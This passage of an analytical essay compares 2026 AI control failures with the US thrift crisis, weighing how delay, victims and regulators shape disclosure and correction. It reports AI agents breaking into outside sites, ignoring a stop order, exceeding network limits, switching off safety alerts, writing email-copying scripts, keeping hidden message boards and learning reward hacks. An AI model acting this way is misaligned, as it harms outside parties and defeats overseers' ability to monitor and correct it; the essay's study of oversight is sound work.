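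In October, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a difficult mathematics test for AI models. Epoch AI noticed them on the 20th. The research company Trajectory Labs had been running the agents in an experiment and identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model it was, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on other reporting. The story became public on 16 November.

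OpenAI itself published some cases that had no outside victim to complain. On 16 September, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary reporting scheme, along with six reports on the previous six months. In one published case, on 27 May, a model working on a mathematical proof resumed looking for another team's work after a researcher had told it to stop. The researcher noticed before the monitoring system raised an alert, and OpenAI temporarily withdrew the model.

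Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* reports that on 20 September monitoring flagged an agent about 15 minutes after it got outside its permitted network access. A researcher began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened or switched off internal safety alerts during two coding tasks. OpenAI said that no outside party was affected and that it had no satisfying explanation. On 18 November it described an agent that had written scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

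| Incident (2026) | First internal signal | Developer's recognition | Public disclosure | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | About 26 May; further alerts on 27 June and 5 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | The victim, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | Unclear; visits from OpenAI addresses on 21–22 June | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | 4 September; OpenAI confirmed on the 5th | Outside researchers and Reuters |
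| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems | Unclear | September at the latest | 12 May as an attack; September as OpenAI's | The victim, then outside researchers |
| OpenAI's agents and the Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Late September | Mills credits the recent disclosures to OpenAI and outside researchers together |
| Anthropic's models and outside organisations | Unclear; the tests went back to April | July | 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
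| Gemini agents on Epoch AI's site | 20 October, at Epoch AI | Unclear | 16 November | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs |
| OpenAI's model seeking another team's work | 27 May | 27 May or soon after | 16 September or later | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent outside its network limits | 20 September, within about 15 minutes | The same day | Late September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents and the safety alerts | Unclear | October at the latest | October | OpenAI |
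| OpenAI's agent and the email scripts | Unclear | November at the latest | 18 November | OpenAI |

### Victims in place of creditors

In the first three cases in the table, people outside the company forced the failure into the open, as depositors and overnight lenders do with a bank. Hugging Face and RubyGems did not need OpenAI's permission to publish what they knew. The wiki's pages were public, so the researchers who found it could read them. These cases support the optimists' premise that AI failures hurt people who then complain.

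A victim is still in a weaker position than a creditor, because the victim may not know who caused the damage. A saver knows which thrift owes her money. RubyGems knew within a day that it was under attack, but didn't learn who was behind it for four months. The wiki's moderator deleted the agents' pages, which was a sensible response to vandalism but didn't alert OpenAI's regulators. Both cases were also fairly easy to trace, since many of the agents had put OpenAI's name or initials in their usernames or files. If an agent were more careful, its victim might be unable to identify who was responsible.

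A complaint also has less effect than a withdrawal. A bank that cannot pay closes, whatever its managers think. OpenAI could answer Hugging Face, stop the test that caused the trouble and stay in business. The later consequences came from officials. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and that other states asked it to preserve documents. In September Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October and called the company's decision to continue testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Investigators with legal powers can obtain records that no victim has, but these investigations began after the incident was already public.

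The last four rows of the table count against the most pessimistic claim, that a failure without a victim will never come out. OpenAI found and published these cases, and on 20 September it went from alert to shutdown in an afternoon. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because all four disclosures came after the Hugging Face break-in, when legislators and reporters were already asking for more disclosure. They do not show what OpenAI would have published without that pressure. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and has said that its list is incomplete.

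The bigger limitation is that the table contains only cases that somebody discovered and made public. Suppose AI companies have 1,000 control failures in a year, and 100 of them damage someone else's systems. Outsiders expose half of those 100, and the companies publish one in fifty of the other 900. The public then knows of 50 failures that damaged someone else's systems and 18 that didn't. A reader would conclude that about three quarters of control failures do such damage, when the true figure is one in ten.

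The real proportions are unknown, but the hidden part is probably large. Mills's unnamed sources told her that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents from recent months, many of which had not become public. The count is a poor guide to how many serious failures there have been, because it includes unsuccessful attempts and tests in which researchers tried to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm. But it suggests that ten rows are a very small and unrepresentative sample.

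Two independent searches could give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose OpenAI's review lists 40 incidents on public websites, outside researchers list 20, and 10 are on both lists. The researchers have found a quarter of OpenAI's incidents. If they have also found a quarter of the incidents OpenAI missed, the total is about 80, and 30 of those are on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches find obvious incidents more easily than subtle ones. The method doesn't work for failures inside a company's own network, because outsiders can't search there.

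### Could a rule replace the victim?

Prompt corrective action, in which a fixed sign of trouble obliges someone to act, is the obvious model for failures that leave no one to complain. On 16 October three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling "control incidents", which they defined as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits or human oversight. A Senate bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report some security incidents within 72 hours had not become law, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. Neither the practices nor the bill would oblige a developer to stop anything.

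A stricter rule might require a run to stop if an alert links an AI system to unauthorised activity on a network, and allow only someone outside the team to restart it. It would have taken the decision away from OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Bank supervisors never get such a prompt signal from a bank's capital.

A rule that stopped a run for every incident would be hard to apply because there are so many. If the tens of thousands of incidents that Mills describes came to 30,000 over six months, the rule would apply about 165 times a day. Developers would have to limit it to serious incidents, and its effect would then depend almost entirely on how they defined "serious". The on-call staff on 27 June had to make that judgement with the evidence in front of them, and they decided that the test could continue. A written threshold would help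 only if the people who wrote it had foreseen that agents passing messages to one another should count as serious. The rule would also depend on working monitors, and in the October cases the agents had weakened or switched off the alerts.

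## What delay costs in each case

Stopping an AI test on limited evidence means accepting a definite loss now in the hope of avoiding a larger one later. American thrift supervisors faced a similar choice about insolvent lenders around 1980 and waited. Economists have since estimated whether waiting saved the public money.

### How the supervisors' bet turned out

DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, treat forbearance as a bet that waiting would reduce the cost. They started with the 996 thrifts that did not meet capital requirements at the end of 1979, about a quarter of all federally insured thrifts. They removed 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and traced the other 952 until July 1992. This sample includes the cases in which waiting worked, all of which would be missing from a sample of thrifts that eventually failed.

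Closing the insolvent thrifts among the 952 in 1980 would have cost an estimated $8.36bn. That figure comes from revaluing the thrifts' loans and deposits at market rates, much as Kane and Yu did for later years, and adding the expense of closing them. The authorities eventually closed 361 of the thrifts and recorded costs totalling $49.7bn.

The later closures cost $20.34bn, discounted to 1980 at the interest rates on government debt, which was more than twice the cost of acting at once. DeGennaro and Thomson also chose the assumptions about loan and deposit terms that made early closure look most expensive. Early closure then cost $14.71bn, still $5.6bn less than waiting.

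The supervisors lost this bet even though interest rates fell as they had hoped. By July 1992, 391 of the 952 thrifts had survived or merged into an institution that had. The other 561 had failed, were under government control, or had merged into a thrift that had failed or was under government control. GAO, the congressional auditor, found in an earlier study that of 222 thrifts insolvent by ordinary accounting at the end of 1982, only 65 were solvent by September 1986, despite falling rates and an economic recovery.

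The weakest part of DeGennaro and Thomson's estimate is the cost of closing a thrift, which they put at 0.5% of its assets. Kane and Yu think this is far too low and cite a study of failed banks that found 10%. Thomson replied that the true figure for those banks was 3.5%. The 952 thrifts had assets of about $140bn, so each extra percentage point adds $1.4bn to the cost of acting in 1980. At 3.5%, acting would have cost about $12.6bn, still clearly less than waiting. Acting and waiting would have cost the same if the figure were about 9%.

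DeGennaro and Thomson also left out costs that would count against waiting. Another 103 of their thrifts merged into thrifts outside the sample that later failed, and those failures cost about $12bn in 1980 money. Some of that cost presumably came from the absorbed thrifts, but DeGennaro and Thomson counted none of it. Their conclusion seems right on balance, though its margin is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

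The Congressional Budget Office reached a similar conclusion by another method, comparing what 1,130 failed thrifts cost with what they would have cost if supervisors had closed them as soon as they became insolvent. It attributed $66bn of the $127bn bill to delay, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. Because this method starts from the failures, it could overstate the cost of delay by leaving out thrifts that recovered. But the Budget Office argued in American Banker's *Budget Office Took Pains in Estimating Bailout* that allowing for those thrifts lowered the estimate by only $1.5bn. It expected 70% of the apparent recoveries to fail eventually.

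Delay remained expensive after Congress passed the 1991 banking act. *When time is not on our side* (Cole and White, 2017) estimates that delay accounted for up to $18.5bn, or 37%, of the $49.8bn cost of 433 bank closures between 2007 and 2014.

### Gambling for resurrection

A hidden loss can grow because the owners of an insolvent thrift have a reason to take bets that the owners of a solvent one would refuse. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Romer and Weingast (1991) explain in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* that the owners had little or nothing to lose if a risky investment failed, because the insurer would cover the extra loss. If it succeeded, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners would keep the gain.

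The imaginary thrift is $34.6m short at market value. Suppose it takes in another $40m of deposits and spends the money on an office block, which has a 25% chance of being worth $90m and a 75% chance of being worth $10m. The block is worth $30m on average, so the project loses $10m on average.

| | Close the thrift now | Office block succeeds (25%) | Office block fails (75%) | Average if it builds |
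|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners receive | $0 | $15.4m | $0 | $3.85m |
| Insurer pays | $34.6m | $0 | $64.6m | $48.45m |

The owners gain $3.85m by building, even though the project loses $10m. The insurer's expected bill rises by the sum of the two, $13.85m. This can happen without anyone committing fraud or misjudging the odds.

The figures that Kane and Yu reproduce fit this account. Thrifts that the authorities dealt with in 1982 had been insolvent for about 13 months on average, and cost 4.6 cents per dollar of assets. For those dealt with in 1988, the averages were 42 months and 31 cents. But gambling can't explain the whole increase, since falling property prices hurt cautious lenders too. The supervisors may also have dealt with the easier cases first.

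The growth in official estimates is an even less reliable guide to what delay cost. Romer and Weingast recount that the Bank Board's chairman told Congress in late 1985 that the FSLIC needed another $14bn to $15bn. Estimates of the problem had risen to $50bn when Congress acted nearly two years later, and to $200bn by 1989. Some of the increase was new damage, but some was old damage that officials had only just counted. Kane and Yu's market-value method gives a shortfall of $31.8bn at the end of 1985, about twice what the chairman said was needed.

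Economists also disagree about how common gambling was. According to Kane and Yu, the economists George Benston and Mike Carhill used the same financial reports to argue that many troubled thrifts avoided excessive risks and that forbearance was profitable for taxpayers. The first claim could be true even if the bill was large, because a reckless minority can do a lot of damage. The second contradicts Kane and Yu. Kane and Yu's yearly counts show that 747 insolvent thrifts recovered between 1986 and 1989, but another 864 became insolvent, so the recoveries did not clear the backlog.

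### When waiting is the better bet

Waiting can still be sensible. Suppose a thrift's loss is 10, and there is a 40% chance that it will vanish and a 60% chance that it will double. The average cost of waiting is:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12

Suppose closing a thrift now costs 10, while waiting costs nothing if the thrift recovers and 20 if it doesn't. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of recovery is above 50%, and more expensive if it is below. At 60%, for example, waiting costs 8 on average.

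If waiting either eliminates the loss or multiplies it by M, it reduces the expected loss only when the chance of recovery exceeds 1 − 1/M. That threshold is 50% if the loss would double and 75% if it would quadruple.

About 41% of the thrifts in DeGennaro and Thomson's study survived, which is close to the recovery rate in the first example. If the losses of 1980 were evenly distributed, the thrifts that later failed accounted for about $4.9bn of the $8.36bn. They eventually cost at least $20.34bn, about four times as much, so roughly 75% of the thrifts would have had to recover for waiting to break even. Gambling for resurrection, which happens only if the supervisor waits, worsens the odds by increasing M.

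A short wait with a fixed end has a better record. Kane and Yu calculated the effect of delaying the FSLIC's settlement of its insolvent thrifts by exactly one year, with a net disposal cost of 9% of assets. Waiting from the end of 1985 or 1987 would have lost $9.8bn or $12.1bn, while waiting from the end of 1986 or 1988 would have saved $15.7bn or $29bn. These figures leave out the thrifts that became insolvent during each year, and Kane and Yu doubt that even the waits from 1986 and 1988 would have produced a net benefit once these thrifts and wasteful building are included. Still, they suggest that the greater mistake was to extend the wait repeatedly.

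The FSLIC also waited without taking a claim on any recovery. If a thrift went from a shortfall of 10 to a surplus of 5, its owners kept the 5, although the FSLIC had carried the risk. Kane and Yu argue that a private guarantor would have demanded shares or a similar claim. With such a claim, the FSLIC could have used its gains on the thrifts that survived to pay for some of the failures.

*Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* makes a theoretical case for some delay too. It models a regulator who watches depositors withdraw money after bad news and must decide when to intervene. In the model, fast intervention cannot both minimise public losses and be the best policy. Closing a bank quickly can also cut off sound borrowers. Verner (2026), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, notes that critics blame supervisors both for costly delay and for restricting credit too much.

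The thrift crisis gives only limited support to the argument about credit. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares American states with different levels of forbearance. Because local conditions might have influenced forbearance, the study uses the spread of a type of bank charter in the 1800s to isolate its effect. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, but larger falls in credit, property and output after 1989. The study estimates that stricter policy could have prevented the recession of 1990–91. This is a strong claim given its reliance on a nineteenth-century charter, but the study suggests that forbearance delayed some of the economic damage and made it worse.

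### If correction can become impossible

Someone else can cover a bank's losses, as taxpayers covered most of the thrifts' losses. Delay also diverted money into buildings that nobody needed, and DeGennaro and Thomson cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the crisis cost $200bn in lost output from 1981 to 1990. That output can't be recovered, but Congress was still able to end the crisis in 1989.

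As with bank losses, late compensation is better than none for many AI control failures. If an agent deletes a customer's files, for example, the developer can restore them or pay compensation. But no payment can restore control once a failure has passed the point of no return.

Suppose each month of delay carries a 5% chance that correction becomes impossible. After n months, the chance that people can still correct the failure is 0.95ⁿ. The table compares this with a monthly risk of 0.1%. Both percentages are invented, and no evidence supports 5% over another figure.

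| Length of delay | Still correctable at 5% a month | Still correctable at 0.1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74% | 99.4% |
| 12 months | 54% | 98.8% |
| 5 years | 5% | 94% |

In the Hugging Face case, 55 days passed between the first internal sign and recognition. A delay of that length would remove the chance of correction about 9% of the time at the higher rate and about 0.2% of the time at the lower rate. At the lower rate, 0.1%, there is little reason for great urgency over days or weeks unless the possible loss is enormous. But a nine-year delay, like the one from 1980 to 1989 in the thrift case, would still remove the chance of correction about one time in ten at that rate.

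The size of the irreversible loss also matters at either rate. In the bank example with a 60% chance of recovery, waiting saves 2 on average. If the wait lasts a month and adds a 5% chance of a further, irreversible loss, waiting stops being worthwhile once that further loss exceeds 40, four times the original loss. If the added chance is 0.1%, the threshold is 2,000. A company worried about a damaged database could reasonably wait at 0.1%, but a government worried about permanent loss of control over important systems might not.

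A constant monthly risk is also unrealistic, because many AI control failures are trivial breaches that will probably never become irreversible. Suppose half of all failures carry a monthly risk of 10% and the other half carry none. The average risk in the first month is again 5%, but 64% of the failures are still correctable after a year, compared with 54% in the table. The proportion never falls below half. A failure that has persisted for years without getting worse is therefore more likely to be one of the harmless ones, unless something has changed to make it more dangerous.

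AI developers can also often pause a system while they investigate, then restart it. Bank supervisors lacked this option because a bank that stops paying its depositors for a week may never reopen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that, since the break-in, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing one test is a minor disruption compared with pausing a whole research programme, and OpenAI says its wider pause in training caused significant cost and delay.

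### What would make an AI failure grow

Gambling for resurrection does not carry over directly to an AI system, because the system has no owners with limited liability. But training can have a similar effect if it rewards a system for breaking its limits. OpenAI found that models in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings in forbidden ways, and that some received rewards for it. It also found that this may have contributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

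Suppose a model uses a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds that it will do so. After five rounds it uses the shortcut in about 24% of attempts, and after ten rounds in about 91%. Real training is much less regular, and developers try to penalise known shortcuts. But the example shows how a failure could grow while the model's scores improve, without the developer deciding to take any extra risk.

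A supervisor who only counts breaches could miss this growth. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training run in which the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant while more serious kinds, such as sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

Wider access would increase the damage from an existing fault. A system that ignores limits on one company's network can do more harm if a thousand companies install it, or if its owner lets it make payments. Greater capability could have the same effect, because a stronger agent may get around a restriction that stops a weaker one with the same tendency. If the monthly risk of irreversibility started at 1% and capability growth raised it by one percentage point each month, the chance of correction would be 81% after six months and 44% after twelve. Anyone judging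 by the first few months would overestimate how much time remained.

Dependence on the system would make the failure harder to correct even if the fault stayed the same. When the software system first widens its permissions, its owner might be able to replace it in a week. A year later, hundreds of other programs might rely on it. An insolvent thrift, by contrast, tends to become less worth preserving, because, as Kane and Yu observe, its skilled employees leave and its loyal savers drift away. An AI system with an undetected failure could become more valuable every month, so withdrawing it would cause a greater immediate loss.

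### What would make it shrink

AI developers also replace their products quickly. A thrift might hold a bad 30-year mortgage for decades, while a developer may retire a faulty model within a year because a better one is ready. If the successor does not share the fault, the failure ends without anyone recognising it. Retraining could also end a failure that nobody has recognised. A reward hack is a way for a model to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that claim does not cover hacks it has not observed.

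Changing the instructions and software around a model can reduce failures even if the model itself stays the same. After the break-in, OpenAI created a new test and found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software from its public products. The result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible, but it suggests that an ordinary product update could reduce some failures by accident, much as a fall in interest rates reduced the thrifts' losses.

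Accidental repairs may not last, though. When OpenAI rebuilt the internal service its agents had overloaded in July, it also wiped the message board the agents had been using on it. The leaders of the response did not know the board existed, and agents had set up another by 8 July.

Replacing a model may also leave part of the problem behind. After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, stopped work on other models derived from it, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A routine upgrade might not have included the last two steps. A fault could pass to a new model that learned from the old one, and an unauthorised account could stay open after the model that created it was retired. A developer that did not know the old model had broken its limits would have little reason to check for either.

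## Whether AI regulators have the thrift supervisors' reasons to look away

A regulator that wanted to know the results could order a developer to make such checks. Thrift supervisors, however, often knew that a thrift was insolvent and did nothing about it. Economists disagree about why, and the disagreement matters for AI because some explanations depend on things that only a bank supervisor has, such as an insurance fund.

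### Officials with careers to protect

The Ohio run of March 1985 surprised savers, but state officials had known about its cause since 1980. *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (Kane, 1989) reconstructs the case from legislative hearings and sworn depositions. State examiners found that Home State Savings Bank was dangerously exposed to E.S.M., the bond dealer whose collapse later ruined the bank. The examiners recommended strong and immediate action while the losses were still small, but successive heads of the state's savings and loan division declined to take it. They negotiated nonbinding agreements, which Home State ignored, and kept approving its new branches. The private insurance fund approved every dividend Home State requested.

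Kane distinguishes two delays. Officials are slow to see the danger in a new kind of lending, and then slow to act on what they have seen. Ohio's delay was mostly of the second kind, which Kane attributes to officials' short terms in office. An official who closes a lender gets the blame at once, while one who leaves it open may pass the problem to a successor and move to a better job with his reputation intact. At the federal level, the FSLIC did not have to book the losses of thrifts that it left open, and Kane and Yu argue that this protected the careers of its top officials. But officials don't always give in to these incentives. Kane reports that state insurance funds in Pennsylvania and North Carolina put their affairs in order.

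The Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), thinks this account fails to distinguish agency heads from career examiners. Agency heads know that they will leave soon, while examiners may have no plans to leave and cannot overrule a superior who wants to wait. The Ohio case supports his distinction, since the examiners urged action and political appointees refused it. Tarullo also doubts that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, because a rigorous recruit is more useful to a bank than a compliant one.

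### A supervisor who wants to look competent

Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor (1993), in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation*, show that a supervisor may delay closing a bank even without a job offer. The supervisor in their model wants to be seen as good at monitoring banks. He checks how much risk a bank is taking, later sees how much capital it has left, and decides whether to close it. Outsiders cannot watch him work, so they judge him by what happens to the bank.

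A simplified version with invented figures shows why he waits.

1. Half of all supervisors are able and half are poor. A bank goes bad 10% of the time under an able supervisor and 40% of the time under a poor one.
2. When a bank visibly fails, people lower their opinion of its supervisor. Failures are four times as common under poor supervisors, so the chance that this one is able falls from 50% to 20%.
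3. A supervisor learns privately that his bank has gone bad. If he closes it, everyone sees the failure and his reputation falls to 20%.
4. If he waits, there is a 30% chance that the bank recovers and nobody finds out. People then put the chance that he is able at about 56%. Otherwise the bank fails later and his reputation falls to 20% anyway. On average, waiting leaves him at about 31%.

The supervisor therefore waits. Public cynicism would not change this, because the 56% already rests on the assumption that everyone knows supervisors wait. If the bank's loss of 10 disappears when it recovers and doubles when it doesn't, waiting costs the public 14 on average, compared with 10 for closing the bank at once. Boot and Thakor add that a bank also takes more risk from the start if it expects a lenient supervisor.

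The argument assumes that a late failure hurts the supervisor's reputation no more than an early one. If people instead conclude that anyone who hid a failure must be a poor supervisor, his reputation falls to zero if the bank fails later. His average reputation from waiting then drops to about 17%, so he does better by closing the bank.

Congress created a penalty of roughly this kind in 1991. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund a material amount, an inspector general must investigate how the agency supervised the bank. Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the prospect of such an investigation makes them tougher. They generally told him that any one bank's failure is unlikely and far off, whereas ignoring their superiors' priorities would hurt their careers immediately. He admits that this was not a scientific survey, but the supervisors' answers suggest why the penalty may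 be too weak.

Reputation can also give a supervisor a respectable reason to keep quiet. If closing one bank makes savers doubt every other bank he has examined, they may withdraw money from sound banks too, so keeping quiet would protect the public as well as himself.

### Pressure from Congress

Romer and Weingast place most of the responsibility for the delays of 1985 to 1987 on Congress, and think ordinary politics explains most of its behavior. Members seeking re-election can win support by taking up constituents' complaints with federal agencies. A thrift owner who resents an examiner knows to call their representative, but the taxpayers who will eventually pay don't know there is a problem. In 1980 there were nearly 4,000 insured thrifts, or about nine for each of the 435 House districts.

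Members of Congress seldom have to intervene openly, because their committees can reduce an agency's powers or block the money it needs, and agencies usually avoid offending them. When the Bank Board proposed to be tougher, Congress stopped it from enforcing some existing rules and relaxed others. Congress also gave the FSLIC less money in 1987 than the Board had requested two years earlier.

Romer and Weingast accept that incompetent supervisors, fraud and campaign money each explain part of the disaster. But even a competent, honest supervisor cannot close many thrifts without the money to repay savers. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, spreads the blame more evenly, describing a "joint policy crime" by an insurer that chose to wait and a Congress that refused it the staff and capital to do anything else.

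Bank supervisors still faced political pressure after the thrift crisis. In January 2006 the federal banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending. Tarullo recounts that members of both parties complained, and said at a hearing that September that the guidance would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. Hardly anyone campaigns for banks to lend less in good times, whereas a polluting factory has neighbours who want stricter enforcement.

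### Evidence from other banks

These theories all predict delay, so the thrift crisis alone cannot show which is right. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) studied bank failures in 21 emerging economies in the 1990s. They found that governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the banking system as a whole was weak, even after controlling for economic conditions, financial crises and bank size.

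The effect was stronger where the government had a large budget deficit. Part of the delay may have come from a shortage of money, since a government already borrowing heavily may be unable to pay for several rescues at once. But a deficit can also make officials keener to hide a new bill, so the result does not show whether they were unable or unwilling to act.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to separating them. At many American banks, federal and state examiners take turns applying the same rules to the same bank, on a timetable the bank does not control. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades.

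The gap was related to how much weight each examiner gave the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the claim that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. This finding counts against the career motive for examiners, but it is little evidence about the motives of the political appointees who overruled Ohio's examiners in the 1980s.

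The study is good evidence that willingness matters, because both sets of examiners had access to the same banks. Concern for the local economy seems a more likely reason for leniency than private ambition. An examiner might sincerely believe he was protecting jobs.

### How supervisors missed Silicon Valley Bank

In the bank failures of 2023, supervisors missed some risks and hesitated to act on others. Tarullo draws on the supervisory documents that the Federal Reserve released after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years, had given up its protection against rising interest rates, and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. Its supervisors do not seem to have grasped how much it could lose on its bonds. They were apparently reassured by the low risk of default, but the bonds would still lose value if rates rose.

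In other respects the supervisors saw trouble and responded weakly. When the bank's own models gave bad results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its behaviour, and the supervisors did not react quickly or firmly. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a required cash buffer. The supervisors took no action, and may have accepted management's claim that the shortfall was merely "operational".

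Lack of staff explains some of this. The assets of the five largest American bank groups grew from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, while the number of examiners at one of the three federal agencies grew by only about 27%. The FDIC blamed its poor oversight of Signature Bank partly on unfilled posts and inexperienced staff. But the Cato Institute, writing about the 2008 crisis, argues that a lack of information, expertise or resources was not the main problem. A shortage of staff can also be a policy choice, as when the Federal Reserve announced plans in 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

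In Tarullo's own explanation, diligent examiners whose superiors want strict supervision can still miss the greatest danger at a bank while burdening it with minor demands. Agency heads give examiners a list of priorities. Examiners know that their superiors will judge them by the list, so they work through it thoroughly and have little time for anything else. An examiner who pursues a new danger outside the list risks a rebuke for neglecting his assigned work.

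Nobody outside the agency is well placed to correct an examiner who is too lenient. A bank that thinks its examiner is too strict will complain to his superiors or to a friendly member of Congress, but it has no reason to report leniency, and the public cannot detect it.

Tarullo warns against reading too much into a few failures, because official inquiries seldom describe the banks that supervisors saved. He also says that supervisors do not appear to have delayed closing banks during the 2007–2009 crisis. Cole and White's estimate of what delay cost during the crisis and in the following years suggests that they did.

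### Whether AI regulators are in the same position

Several public bodies show how far these explanations apply to AI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the technology ministry, test models by agreement with the developers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m for each violation of SB 53.

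| | Bank Board in the 1980s | EU AI Office | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fund to protect | The FSLIC | None | None | None | None |
| Past approvals to defend | Charters, mergers and accounting rules | A code of practice, but no models | No formal approvals | No formal approvals | No approvals of models |
| Power to stop | Could close a thrift | Can demand a model's withdrawal | None | None | Penalties only; wider powers proposed |
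| Staff | Too few for the number of insolvent thrifts | More than 100, with many other duties | A small unit in a standards agency | More than 100 technical staff | An emergency agency and state lawyers |
| Political sponsors | Congress | The Commission | The president and commerce secretary | Ministers | The governor and legislature |
| Duty to promote the industry | Yes, through home lending | Yes | Yes | Its ministry has one | No formal duty, but a large tax interest |

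The American and British testing bodies have little of the motive that Boot and Thakor describe. They have no power to stop a system, so people cannot blame them for leaving it running, and they lose little by reporting bad news. One published result suggests that the British institute does not want to look away. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, had attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

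But the testers rely on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes one report could offer less access to its next model. A bank cannot restrict its examiner's access like this. CAISI and the British institute might therefore soften their findings to keep their access, a motive that thrift supervisors did not have.

None of the four bodies licenses AI models, so none has to explain why it approved a dangerous one. The Bank Board had approved the mergers and the accounting rules that hid many of the thrifts' losses. Licensing would let an AI regulator keep a model off the market, but it would also give the regulator past approvals to defend. California's register of AI auditors could create a milder version of the problem, since the state would share the embarrassment if a registered auditor passed a developer that had lost control of a system. One solution is to have a separate office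 investigate failures, as the inspectors general do in banking.

The duty to promote the industry is a closer match. The EU AI Office has to encourage the use of AI in Europe as well as enforce the law. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its name in June 2025, it called the centre industry's main point of contact in the government and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. An official with both duties may sincerely believe that a slow investigation strikes the right balance, much as a state bank examiner may put local jobs first.

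Political pressure would probably reach AI regulators by a different route. Thrifts had owners and borrowers in almost every congressional district, but few members of Congress represent a leading American AI developer, because there are perhaps half a dozen and most are near San Francisco. AI also has organised critics, including unions, writers and parents' groups, although most of them are worried about harms other than control failures. But presidents and ministers regard AI as a source of national power, and nobody thought of thrifts that way. The president was mostly passive in Romer and Weingast's account of the thrift crisis. An American president who takes a close interest in AI could put more pressure on one agency than dozens of members of Congress.

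The AI bodies have little protection from such pressure. Tarullo suggests that Congress may have given bank regulators their own income and some independence partly to restrain itself, knowing that it would want laxer supervision once a crisis faded. All four AI bodies are part of ordinary government and depend on its budgets, so a government could make them more lenient without changing any law. Tarullo calls this kind of loosening in bank supervision "stealth deregulation" and gives the example of 2025, when agency heads told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Outsiders could not tell which checks the examiners then dropped.

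Brown and Dinç's finding may also carry over. If one of five developers has to withdraw its system, customers can move to the other four, but if all five have the same fault, a regulator must either shut down a large part of the economy's software or tolerate the fault. The disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 may have made it less embarrassing for each company to admit a fault, but they also make it harder for a regulator to single out one of them.

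Agarwal and colleagues' study suggests a simple check on leniency. Two public bodies could test the same AI model in turn, without seeing each other's results, and publish both sets of results. If one body consistently found less to worry about, people could ask why. This would work better for repeatable tests than for incidents inside a company that only one body had been allowed to examine.

### Unwilling or unable

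An official looks away if he has the evidence and the power to act on it but chooses not to. The heads of Ohio's savings and loan division did this. In early 1983 the Bank Board had the evidence and the legal power to close hundreds of thrifts, but the FSLIC did not have the money to close them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the power and most of the evidence, but apparently did not understand some of that evidence.

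AI regulators in 2026 mostly lacked evidence of control failures, so stronger penalties for officials who delay would not have helped. Outside researchers, not officials, traced the German wiki and RubyGems incidents to OpenAI's agents. No public evidence suggests that a regulator had a file on either case for months without acting on it, as Ohio's officials did with Home State.

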